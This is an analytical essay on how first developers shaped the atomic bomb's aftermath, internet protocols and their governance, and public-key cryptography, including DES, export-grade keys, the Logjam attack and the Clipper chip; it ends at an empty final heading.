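American secrecy had already failed. The British committee's report reached Moscow in October 1941, and from late 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviets. The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

But Soviet leaders did little with this information at first. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who took over the project in late 1944, had suspected that some of it was a trap. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), the leadership felt no urgency even as the Americans prepared their first test. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, asked for only 400 more staff. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people. The Franck committee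 had predicted that using the bomb would have this effect. Hiroshima probably did at least as much as the spies to shorten the American lead.

The Federation of American Scientists reports estimates that espionage saved the Soviets about two years. Holloway's dates are roughly consistent with this. The Soviets did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1951, and he says they would have built a simpler uranium bomb first if they had obtained the uranium earlier. Without Fuchs's plutonium design, they might therefore have tested a uranium bomb in about 1951, two years after their actual first test. This comparison is crude because the spies may also have helped with enrichment, and Soviet physicists could perhaps have designed a plutonium bomb themselves in less time.

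In August 1945 the Soviet Union had no reliable source of uranium ore, which spies could not supply, and it found the large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946. Kurchatov said that 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Khariton found hidden in a German town, saved a year on the first reactor. The United States also gave some help openly by publishing an official account of its project in August 1945, and the Soviets printed 30,000 copies in translation.

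The Franck committee's forecast of three or four years was nearly right, and Bush had given the same one in 1944. Forecasts grew longer once the monopoly existed. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if they took until 1970. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was too backward and its uranium too poor to produce a bomb quickly.

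### Who counts as a nuclear power

The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body the next year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. It inspects nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons, while the authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the world's uranium and run the plants itself. Both superpowers supported the agency by 1957, so it owes more to their shared interest in limiting the bomb's spread than to America having built the bomb first.

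The same interest produced the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together and opened for signature in 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all other members promise not to acquire the weapons. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to qualify, and has never joined.

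The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, the same status as the United States, so a state did not have to test first to qualify, only early. This rule is a form of legal lock-in. It is very hard to change because an amendment needs the consent of all five states that benefit from it. If the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, the rule would probably have been much the same, since the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote it, would still have wanted to keep others out.

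### Why nobody has used the bomb again

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral norm is part of the reason. The rival explanation is deterrence, the fear of nuclear retaliation. Deterrence explains the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union well, but it does less to explain why the United States did not use the bomb in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, since neither opponent had one. Supporters of the deterrence view can answer that Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, and that American commanders often lacked targets that required a nuclear weapon.

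American leaders did not set out to create this norm. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons. Tannenwald credits anti-nuclear movements, non-nuclear states and Soviet diplomacy with much of the pressure for the norm. Truman did contribute on 10 August 1945, when he barred further atomic attacks without his express order, an early step towards today's rule that only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

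The norm against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than decades of non-use suggest. When Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), nearly 60% approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. The survey does not refute Tannenwald, because her evidence concerns leaders, who may feel the norm more strongly than the public, but it suggests that the norm depends on who holds office.

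### If Germany or the Soviet Union had been first

The Franck committee put the American effort at about three years under wartime pressure. At that pace, a full German programme approved by Speer in mid-1942 would have produced a bomb in mid-1945, after Germany's actual surrender. To have a bomb by mid-1944, Germany would have had to start in mid-1941 and match the American pace with a smaller economy under heavy bombing. Both are unlikely. If Germany had managed it, though, the identity of the first developer would have mattered enormously, because the Nazi government would have had the weapon during a war it was losing. Even a lead of a few months might have let that government survive.

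Imagining a Soviet first bomb means assuming instead that Britain and the United States abandoned the idea in 1941. The Soviets would then have had no American design to copy and no Hiroshima to alarm them. If their project had stayed near its early 1945 size, which Holloway estimates at about 1,000 people or fewer, they would probably have taken until well after 1949 to build a bomb. The Americans, with more money and a supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo, could have overtaken them at any time by restarting their own project.

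If Stalin had held the only bombs for four years, he might have pressed harder over Berlin or Turkey, but he would have had the same difficulty as Truman in turning a few bombs into concessions. The effect on the norm against using nuclear weapons is the most uncertain. If nobody had bombed a city in 1945, leaders might not have learned what the weapon does until a later war, when several states had many more of them.

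### Arms control in 2026

Treaties limiting the American and Russian arsenals have been less durable than the 1967 rule. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that the two countries now have no agreed limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits. His administration wants an agreement that includes China, but no negotiations have begun.

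Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995.

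## The internet's protocols and who governs them

The American military paid for the computer network that grew into the internet, as it had paid for the atomic bomb and the first light-water reactors. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), an office of the Department of Defense, linked the first computers of this network, the ARPANET, in 1969. During the 1970s, researchers working for ARPA wrote TCP/IP, the protocols, or rules, that computers on the internet still follow to exchange data.

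### How packet switching works

Telephone networks of the 1960s used circuit switching, which reserves a channel for the whole of each call. This wastes capacity when computers exchange short bursts of data with long pauses between them. In packet switching, the sending computer splits a message into small blocks, which travel separately over shared lines, and the receiving computer reassembles them. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation in the United States and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory invented the method independently, so packet-switched networks would probably have appeared without ARPA.

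Engineers disagreed about how much the network should do. IBM and the telephone companies preferred virtual circuits, in which the network sets up a connection before data moves and keeps track of it until the exchange ends. The French engineer Louis Pouzin designed the alternative, called the datagram. Each datagram carries its full destination address, and the network forwards it without keeping a record of the conversation.

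TCP/IP sends data in packets called datagrams. The Internet Protocol (IP) covers addressing and forwarding. Routers pass each packet from one network to the next and may lose some on the way. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at the two ends, which number the data, confirm what arrives and resend what doesn't. *A Protocol for Packet Network Intercommunication* (Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, 1974) described all this as a single protocol. The designers later split it in two because some uses cannot wait for lost packets to be resent. In a voice call, for example, a short silence does less harm than a long delay.

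### A military sponsor's priorities

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT who helped to lead the protocols' development, explained their design in a 1988 paper. Clark, in *Designs for an Internet*, reprints the paper with his later comments. The main goal was to connect networks that already existed, beginning with the ARPANET and a military radio network. Below it he ranked seven others:

1. Keep communication going when networks or routers fail.
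2. Support several types of service.
3. Accommodate many kinds of network.
4. Let different organisations manage their own parts.
5. Be cost-effective.
6. Make it easy to attach a computer.
7. Keep account of the resources people use.

Clark wrote that ordering the design goals differently would have produced an entirely different network. The designers put survival first and accounting last because they had a military setting in mind, and in wartime getting equipment working matters more than knowing who used how much of it. He thought a network built mainly for commercial use would have put accounting near the top and survival near the bottom.

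The first goal shaped the design directly. If routers hold the records of a conversation, the conversation ends when those routers fail. The designers therefore kept the records only on the two computers that were communicating, so the conversation could survive any number of router failures as long as some path remained. But routers that keep no records cannot easily measure who is using the network or tell whether a computer is behaving properly. Clark admits that the design had no way of dealing with computers that misbehave. A sender also writes its own return address on each packet, and IP does not check that the address is genuine, which still helps attackers hide.

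Military priorities explain the weak accounting better than the weak security. The word "security" does not appear among Clark's 1988 goals, an omission he now finds odd, though he put it first in a new list in 2008. But the armed forces did want security. In Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), the historian Bradley Fidler describes a separate encrypted network for defence and intelligence users, which engineers began designing in 1973 and had working by 1976. Cerf worked on a classified project of this kind and could not share its cryptography with his colleagues, according to Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*. In 1983 the military moved its computers off the ARPANET because the growing network had become a security risk.

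The civilian network's users mostly knew and trusted one another. Alex McKenzie, who worked for the contractor that built the ARPANET's switching machines, told Xconomy that his colleagues thought they were building a prototype that a better network would replace. Some of the network's openness was also deliberate. According to Xconomy, another veteran recalled that most people at one meeting opposed a form of caller ID for the network because they believed users had a right to be anonymous.

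Clark's ranking is a good guide to the designers' thinking, but he wrote it more than a decade after the main decisions. He now calls two of the 1988 paper's sentences on how networks handle different types of service "seriously and embarrassingly incorrect". A better way to test the sponsor's influence is to look at what designers with other sponsors were building at the same time.

### What other developers were building

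Pouzin led CYCLADES, a French packet-switched network. Russell and Schafer (2014) explain in *In the Shadow of ARPANET and Internet* that it grew out of President de Gaulle's Plan Calcul of 1966, which aimed to build up a national computer industry. French leaders worried about American dominance, especially after the United States refused to supply large computers for their nuclear weapons programme. CYCLADES was not wholly independent of American work, because French engineers had visited and worked with the ARPANET team in Los Angeles from 1969. But Cerf and Kahn, in turn, took the datagram from Pouzin.

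This weakens the military explanation, since a civilian laboratory with quite different aims had already chosen datagrams, the feature Clark connects with wartime survival. The designers' profession seems to have mattered more. *Circuits virtuels et datagrammes* (Schafer, 2007) shows the same split inside France, where the computer scientists of CYCLADES chose datagrams and the state's telecommunications engineers chose virtual circuits.

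Paloque Berges writes that in 1978 the French government backed the telephone engineers' network, Transpac, over CYCLADES. By 1979 the government had cut off Pouzin's funding. Transpac later carried Minitel, a national service that opened in the early 1980s. The telephone company lent households a small terminal for free, and they used it to look up phone numbers, book trains, bank and chat. At its peak, Minitel had about nine million terminals.

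Minitel is the best evidence of what a telephone company would have built. Users paid by the minute on their telephone bills, and the company passed part of the money to whoever ran the service they used. Accounting, the last of Clark's goals, was therefore central to the system, and a small business could earn money from its first day online. But the telephone company also decided who could offer a paid service. Minitel remained mostly French, lost its users to the web and closed in 2012.

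The Soviet Union planned a more ambitious network but built much less of it. In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, proposed a national network called OGAS to collect economic data and help plan production. He wanted a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities and as many as 20,000 local ones. In 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full network, which the finance minister opposed. The historian Benjamin Peters argues that rival ministries, each protecting its own power, defeated the plan. OGAS would have differed from the internet in both design and purpose, since it was mainly meant to inform planners. But because the Soviet government couldn't agree to build the network, it had little chance of setting the world's standard.

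The most plausible alternative first developer may have been AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. ARPA's Larry Roberts asked the company to take over the ARPANET in the early 1970s, and it declined, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol Wars*. AT&T had spent years trying to keep customers from attaching anything to its telephones, including the Hush-A-Phone, a privacy device that fitted on the receiver. The historian Janet Abbate contrasts this with the internet, to which people could connect whatever they liked. If AT&T had taken over the ARPANET, the American network might have looked much more like Minitel. Replacing ARPA with AT&T would probably have changed the design more than replacing ARPA's researchers with Pouzin's.

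### Why TCP/IP beat OSI

In 1975 an international group of researchers, chaired by Cerf, proposed a datagram standard to the committee that set rules for the world's telephone networks. The committee, dominated by telephone engineers, rejected the proposal as too risky. According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), Cerf then gave up the chairmanship, left Stanford University and joined Kahn at ARPA, where they could develop TCP/IP with a small community of contractors. Many of the other researchers joined Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a new project at the International Organization for Standardization.

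OSI's founders wanted a complete set of public standards that would let any maker's computers work together and reduce the power of IBM and the telephone monopolies. By the mid-1980s its victory looked inevitable, with support from computer companies and governments across Europe, North America and Asia. The US government had paid for TCP/IP but was planning to drop it for OSI. The Defense Department accepted advice in 1985 to make the change gradually, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compatible computers from August 1990.

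Russell blames OSI's failure mainly on its open, formal process. Anyone with an interest could take part, including companies that benefited from delay, and IBM's delegates were very good at steering the discussion. Committees argued over the difference between "will" and "should". Computer scientists and telephone engineers never settled their dispute over datagrams, so they put both designs into the standard, making it larger and more complicated.

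Meanwhile, ARPA was paying researchers to write TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP or lose their connection. Companies could use TCP/IP for free, while makers of OSI equipment had to buy each paper copy of the standards from the organisation that issued them. An IBM engineer told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate, but that a manager deciding between an expensive system and a free one that already worked would choose the free one.

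In *OSI*, a message to an internet-history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) says Russell gives too much weight to committees and too little to TCP/IP's head start. With increasing returns, that head start would tend to grow. The two explanations are compatible, because OSI's slow committees gave TCP/IP time to build its lead.

ARPA's role in spreading the design is clearer than its role in inventing it. ARPA had money and no telephone business to protect, and it could make its contractors adopt the design. France had the datagram first, but its government chose to support the telephone company. A rival with ARPA's aims but tied to the telephone industry would probably have failed.

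### Four billion addresses

TCP/IP's designers gave each address 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for a world in which most people own several devices. Clark recalls that someone proposed variable-length addresses in the mid-1970s. The designers rejected the idea because it was hard to build routers that could read such addresses fast enough to handle 1.5 million bits per second, a speed that now seems very modest. He regrets the choice, which had nothing to do with the values of ARPA or its researchers.

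By 1992 the internet's leaders saw that they needed to replace the existing protocol, IPv4, and recommended one from OSI. Engineers revolted and later removed some of those leaders from power. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who helped supervise the engineers' work at the time, disputes that in *OSI*, saying the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. During the 1990s the engineers designed their own replacement, IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses and keeps the basic design of datagrams and simple routers.

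IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. Other measures are lower. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts worldwide use at 43%, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services matching IPv4* (2026). In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the engineer Randy Bush pointed out that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass data to one another. Google's figure counts people, many on phones, whose networks have adopted IPv6 faster than much of the rest of the internet.

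IPv4 and IPv6 cannot communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep running IPv4 as well. Many operators instead let large numbers of devices share one IPv4 address. In 1983 ARPA could force a few hundred computers to change protocols by setting a date. Nobody has that power over billions of devices, and the move to IPv6, which engineers agreed was necessary, has taken almost thirty years to get halfway. A change to the basic design, which most users have no reason to want, would be much harder.

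### American control of names

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. It depends on a master list of endings, such as .org and .fr, which the United States controlled because its government had paid for the early network. For years the computer scientist Jon Postel kept the list under government contracts. In 1998 the Commerce Department handed the work to a new non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), but kept the right to approve changes to the list.

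The American government could use this position for political ends. In 2005, after complaints from conservative groups, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a proposed .xxx ending for pornography. ICANN rejected the proposal in 2007 and approved it only in 2011. Other governments resented America's special role, and they objected more strongly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its oversight. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused four American states' request to stop the handover.

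American oversight lasted 47 years from the first ARPANET link, or 18 from ICANN's creation. It ended because the American government gave it up, and TCP/IP did not have to change. ICANN is still a California company subject to American law, so some of the first developer's advantage remains. When Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's .ru domain in 2022, ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the system working for everyone.

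### China's filters and Lessig's argument

The internet's design has not prevented censorship in China, although many early users expected it to defeat censors because packets can take another route when one is blocked. Hundreds of millions of people there use the same TCP/IP as everyone else but cannot ordinarily reach Google or Wikipedia. China already required all international traffic to pass through approved gateways in 2000, when President Bill Clinton compared its attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall. Its authorities built filters at the gateways that block addresses, return false answers to requests for banned names and cut connections that contain forbidden words. Encryption now hides much of what people read, but censors can respond by blocking the whole site.

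The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig offered an explanation of how this could happen in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the way people have built the world around them. Online, the architecture is software, so whoever writes the software regulates its users. His view resembles Winner's, but Lessig stressed that people can rewrite code. He thought the early internet's freedom came from particular choices, and he expected businesses and governments to change them.

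Lessig compared the networks of two universities in the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug in a computer and use the network anonymously. Harvard allowed only registered machines and could trace what their users did. Both networks used TCP/IP, but Harvard's administrators had added an identity check on top of it.

He was largely right about identity. Websites ask people to log in, advertisers follow them from page to page, and phone companies know their subscribers, so most people online are much easier to identify than the early designers intended. But companies and states achieved this by adding software above and around TCP/IP, without replacing it. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei and its partners proposed a basic protocol called New IP at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, which did not adopt it. The shared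 protocols have lasted because many parties would have to agree to change them, while a single company or government can change the software that runs on top.

### The UN review and the Doha conference

The committee that rejected Cerf's proposal in 1975 belonged to the ITU, whose members are governments. ARPA's contractors developed TCP/IP outside the ITU. As a result, responsibility for the TCP/IP standards passed to loose groups of engineers, while companies, campaigners and academics joined governments in debating wider policy. Supporters call this "multistakeholder" governance. If the telephone companies had built the dominant network, the ITU would probably have set its rules. Since the early 2000s, governments have argued about how much say the ITU should have over the internet's rules.

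A UN summit in 2005 left the existing bodies in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that can discuss policy but cannot make rules. The UN General Assembly reviewed these arrangements and adopted the result by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the present system, welcomed the decision to make the forum permanent. The forum had previously depended on periodic renewal.

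Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that developing countries in the G77 group complained during the talks that governments and companies in richer countries were making too many of the decisions that affected them. Negotiators considered giving governments their own part of the forum but settled on a dialogue among governments that others may also join. The next review is due in 2035.

The dispute moved to the ITU's conference in Doha, which ended on 27 November 2026. Governments had submitted proposals on the agency's role in internet networks, the security of domain names and the management of internet identifiers, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Some also wanted to reopen the international telecommunications treaty, whose 2012 revision the United States and many of its allies had refused to sign. The conference's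 final documents were signed by 158 countries. The ITU's closing announcement covered undersea cables, affordable access and standards for artificial intelligence, but not how governments had resolved the internet proposals.

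## Public-key cryptography, invented twice

Until the mid-1970s, most serious work on cryptography was done in secret by governments. In 1976 and 1977, American academics published the methods that now protect most internet traffic. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already found the main ideas, but the agency kept them classified until 1997. Because both groups had much the same mathematics, the case is unusually good evidence of what changes when a technology has a different first developer.

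### Agreeing on a secret in public

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, which somebody had to deliver safely. Public-key cryptography makes that delivery unnecessary. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5.

1. Alice secretly picks 6. She works out 5⁶, which is 15,625, divides it by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
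2. Bob secretly picks 7. He works out 5⁷, which is 78,125, divides it by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 17.
3. Alice raises 17 to the power 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power 7. After dividing by 23, both have a remainder of 12, which becomes their shared key.

Both have in effect calculated 5⁴², so they reach the same number. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 17, and the best known way to get 12 is to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. That is easy when there are only 22 powers to try. With a prime about 600 digits long, no known method would let an ordinary computer finish in any useful time, though nobody has proved that no such method exists.

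The other famous method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The recipient publishes the product of two large primes, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the primes.

### What GCHQ found

James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, was thinking about the armed forces, for whom distributing keys was difficult and expensive. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he had assumed, like everyone else, that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report that proposed protecting a phone call by having the listener add noise to the line. The listener could subtract the noise afterwards, but an eavesdropper could not. If the recipient took part in the scrambling, the sender did not need a secret.

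Ellis proved in 1970 that written messages could work the same way. He imagined three enormous public look-up tables. The recipient looks up a random number in the first table and sends the result to the sender, who uses it with the second table to encrypt the message. The recipient decrypts it using the third table and the original random number. The tables would be too large to build, so this proved only that a practical method might exist.

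Clifford Cocks supplied one on 20 November 1973, in a note of about a page describing what is essentially RSA. Malcolm Williamson followed in January 1974 with a scheme that passed a message between the two parties three times (*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*), and later thought of the simpler exchange in the example above.

| Idea | GCHQ's secret paper | First open publication | Gap |
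|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | over 6 years |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | over 3 years |
| The simple key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked at Stanford, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of the simple exchange well before he wrote it down, so the last gap understates GCHQ's lead.

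GCHQ had an obvious interest in claiming priority when it released the papers in December 1997, but American evidence supports its claim. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes an October 1976 memo in which an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, credited Williamson's 1974 paper and concluded that the idea was no longer secret.

### Why the first inventor left so little mark

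GCHQ's discovery had almost no effect on the encryption that the public came to use, mainly because it was kept secret, though GCHQ also had doubts about the method. In August 1976, Williamson admitted in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove it secure. He guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Hannigan (2016), then GCHQ's director, explained in *Front doors and strong locks* that the expense of delivering keys had prompted Ellis's search, but that computing was too expensive for the method to be used early on. The internet later made it essential.

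The academics expected strangers to do business over computer networks, where they would need to prove who they were as well as keep secrets. Diffie and Hellman therefore proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. According to Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*, GCHQ's early work did not include the idea. An army has less need of signatures because it already controls who has its equipment.

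Diffie has said that he cared about individual privacy "as opposed to government secrecy", so his values differed from GCHQ's. But almost any university researcher would have published, whatever they thought about privacy. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had devised another way to agree on a key in public, so the idea would probably have come out within a few years without Diffie and Hellman. It mattered less which of them published first than that none of them worked for an intelligence agency.

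The inventors' identity did affect who made money. MIT patented RSA in the United States, and until the patent expired in September 2000, American companies generally needed a licence to use it.

### Whether the secret could have held

The NSA tried to limit the damage. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' society that published Hellman's papers, suggesting that the society might be breaking arms export law. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). That October, Hellman presented two of his students' work at a conference while they stood silently on stage, because a tenured professor was better placed to fight a court case (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

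Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director the month Meyer wrote his letter, first wanted a secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act. A draft bill would have let a government board hold back cryptographic research for up to five years, but it had no chance in Congress. Inman then arranged for researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publication. The arrangement lasted about a decade.

By then the information was hard to contain. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. The NSA had reviewed and approved the government grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

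The agency might have gained a few years by blocking the grant, but probably not decades. One mathematician could work out Cocks's method in a page of notes, without anything like the enrichment plants and uranium ore needed to build a bomb. The growth of computer networks was also giving more researchers a reason to look for such a method.

Publication did less harm to the NSA than Inman had feared, at least at first. He recalled that there was "no demand" for strong encryption outside governments for years after it became available. He said that today he would be more interested in getting good encryption to companies quickly.

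### The 56-bit key

The NSA had more influence over standards than over publication. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher IBM had designed. Banks and other businesses used it widely. DES still needed a shared secret key, but people could now use public-key methods to agree on one.

According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key allows 256 times as many as a 56-bit one. In 1979 Inman called accusations of tampering "totally false", but documents declassified later contradict him. He now says the aim was a cipher strong enough to stop competitors but not a determined state.

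However, the NSA did not simply weaken the cipher. In 1994 an IBM designer revealed that the company had built DES to resist a powerful attack that academics worked out only around 1990, and had kept quiet about it at the NSA's request. The cipher's weakness was its short key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

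The early choice of DES lasted in the form of Triple DES, which applies the old cipher three times. Many banks moved to it because it let them keep much of their existing equipment. American standards allowed it for new encryption until the end of 2023, 46 years after DES became official.

### Export rules and the attacks of 2015

American export law also treated strong encryption as a weapon. In the 1990s, companies could generally sell web software abroad only if it limited keys to 40 bits for the cipher and 512 bits for public-key methods. (Public-key methods need longer keys because there are faster attacks than trying every possible key.) American firms wrote the leading browsers, so these limits became part of the protocol that protects web pages everywhere. The government lifted most of them in January 2000.

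Fifteen years later, researchers found that many servers would still accept the weak keys. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, scanned the web in March 2015 and found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains still supported 512-bit Diffie–Hellman. Their attack, Logjam, worked in three steps:

1. An attacker sitting between a browser and a server alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for the old export version.
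2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs its reply. The signature doesn't cover which version the server chose, so the attacker can relabel the reply as a normal one, and the browser accepts it.
3. The attacker solves for the secret number and can read or change everything that follows.

The last step should have been slow, but most of the work depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable sites used the same one, which was built into the Apache web server. After a week of preparation, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. FREAK, announced two months before Logjam, was a similar attack on RSA that exploited bugs in several browsers.

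Apache's developers had added that prime in 2005, five years after the export limits were largely lifted. No one was trying to keep the weak keys, and removing them took little work. They remained because they seemed harmless, since modern browsers did not request them. Browser makers began rejecting short keys soon after the attacks became public.

The episode is good evidence that a country's rules can outlast their purpose when its companies write the software. It is less clear that another country's rules would have been better. France restricted even the domestic use of strong encryption until the late 1990s, so a French lead in web software might have left the web with weaker keys.

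### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different compromise, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA had designed its cipher, whose 80-bit key made it much stronger than DES. But two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and hand over the halves to investigators with legal authority to listen.

The Clipper chip sold badly, mostly to the government itself. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a phone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could evade the wiretapping the chip was meant to allow. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to find the key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until a false one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use the strong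 cipher without the government being able to listen. The administration had abandoned the chip by 1996.

DES had succeeded partly because businesses in 1977 had few alternatives they trusted. By 1993 they had RSA and free programs such as PGP, which Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991, so a state agency could no longer rely on its technical lead to set the terms for encryption. British officials were slow to accept this. In the run-up to the 1997 election, GCHQ was pressing for a ban on public-key encryption unless the state held everyone's private keys, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*.

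### Open contests

When DES needed replacing, the American standards agency, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held a public contest. It invited designs from around the world in 1997 and considered 15, which the entrants and other experts tried to break. In 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES has keys of 128 bits or more, and the American government later approved it for classified information.

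Belgium gained no special control over AES, since the design was public and free to use. The United States kept some influence by running the contest, but that influence is limited because cryptographers stop trusting a standards body they suspect of cheating. In 2006 NIST adopted a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, and cryptographers soon warned that it could contain a back door. NIST told people to stop using it in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion.

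NIST opened another contest in 2016 to find methods that could resist quantum computers. The mathematician Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and Diffie–Hellman. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024, mostly based on designs by international teams. GCHQ has also become more open. Hannigan said in 2016 that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share" in the early days, but had since published several of Cocks's advances and details of its own failed attempt at a quantum-resistant method.

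### Apple and the British government

Governments still want access to encrypted data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files even under a court order. Britain secretly ordered the company to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature for British users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* that Britain narrowed its demand to users in the United Kingdom after American officials objected, and that Apple went back to court.

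On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the order to Apple existed, which ministers had refused to do for almost two years. It has not yet decided whether the order is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The government says it only wants Apple to keep giving the police the help it has long given them. Being home to the first inventors gives Britain no more control over the mathematics than anyone else has. Its power over Apple comes from the company's wish to sell phones there.

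### China's separate programme

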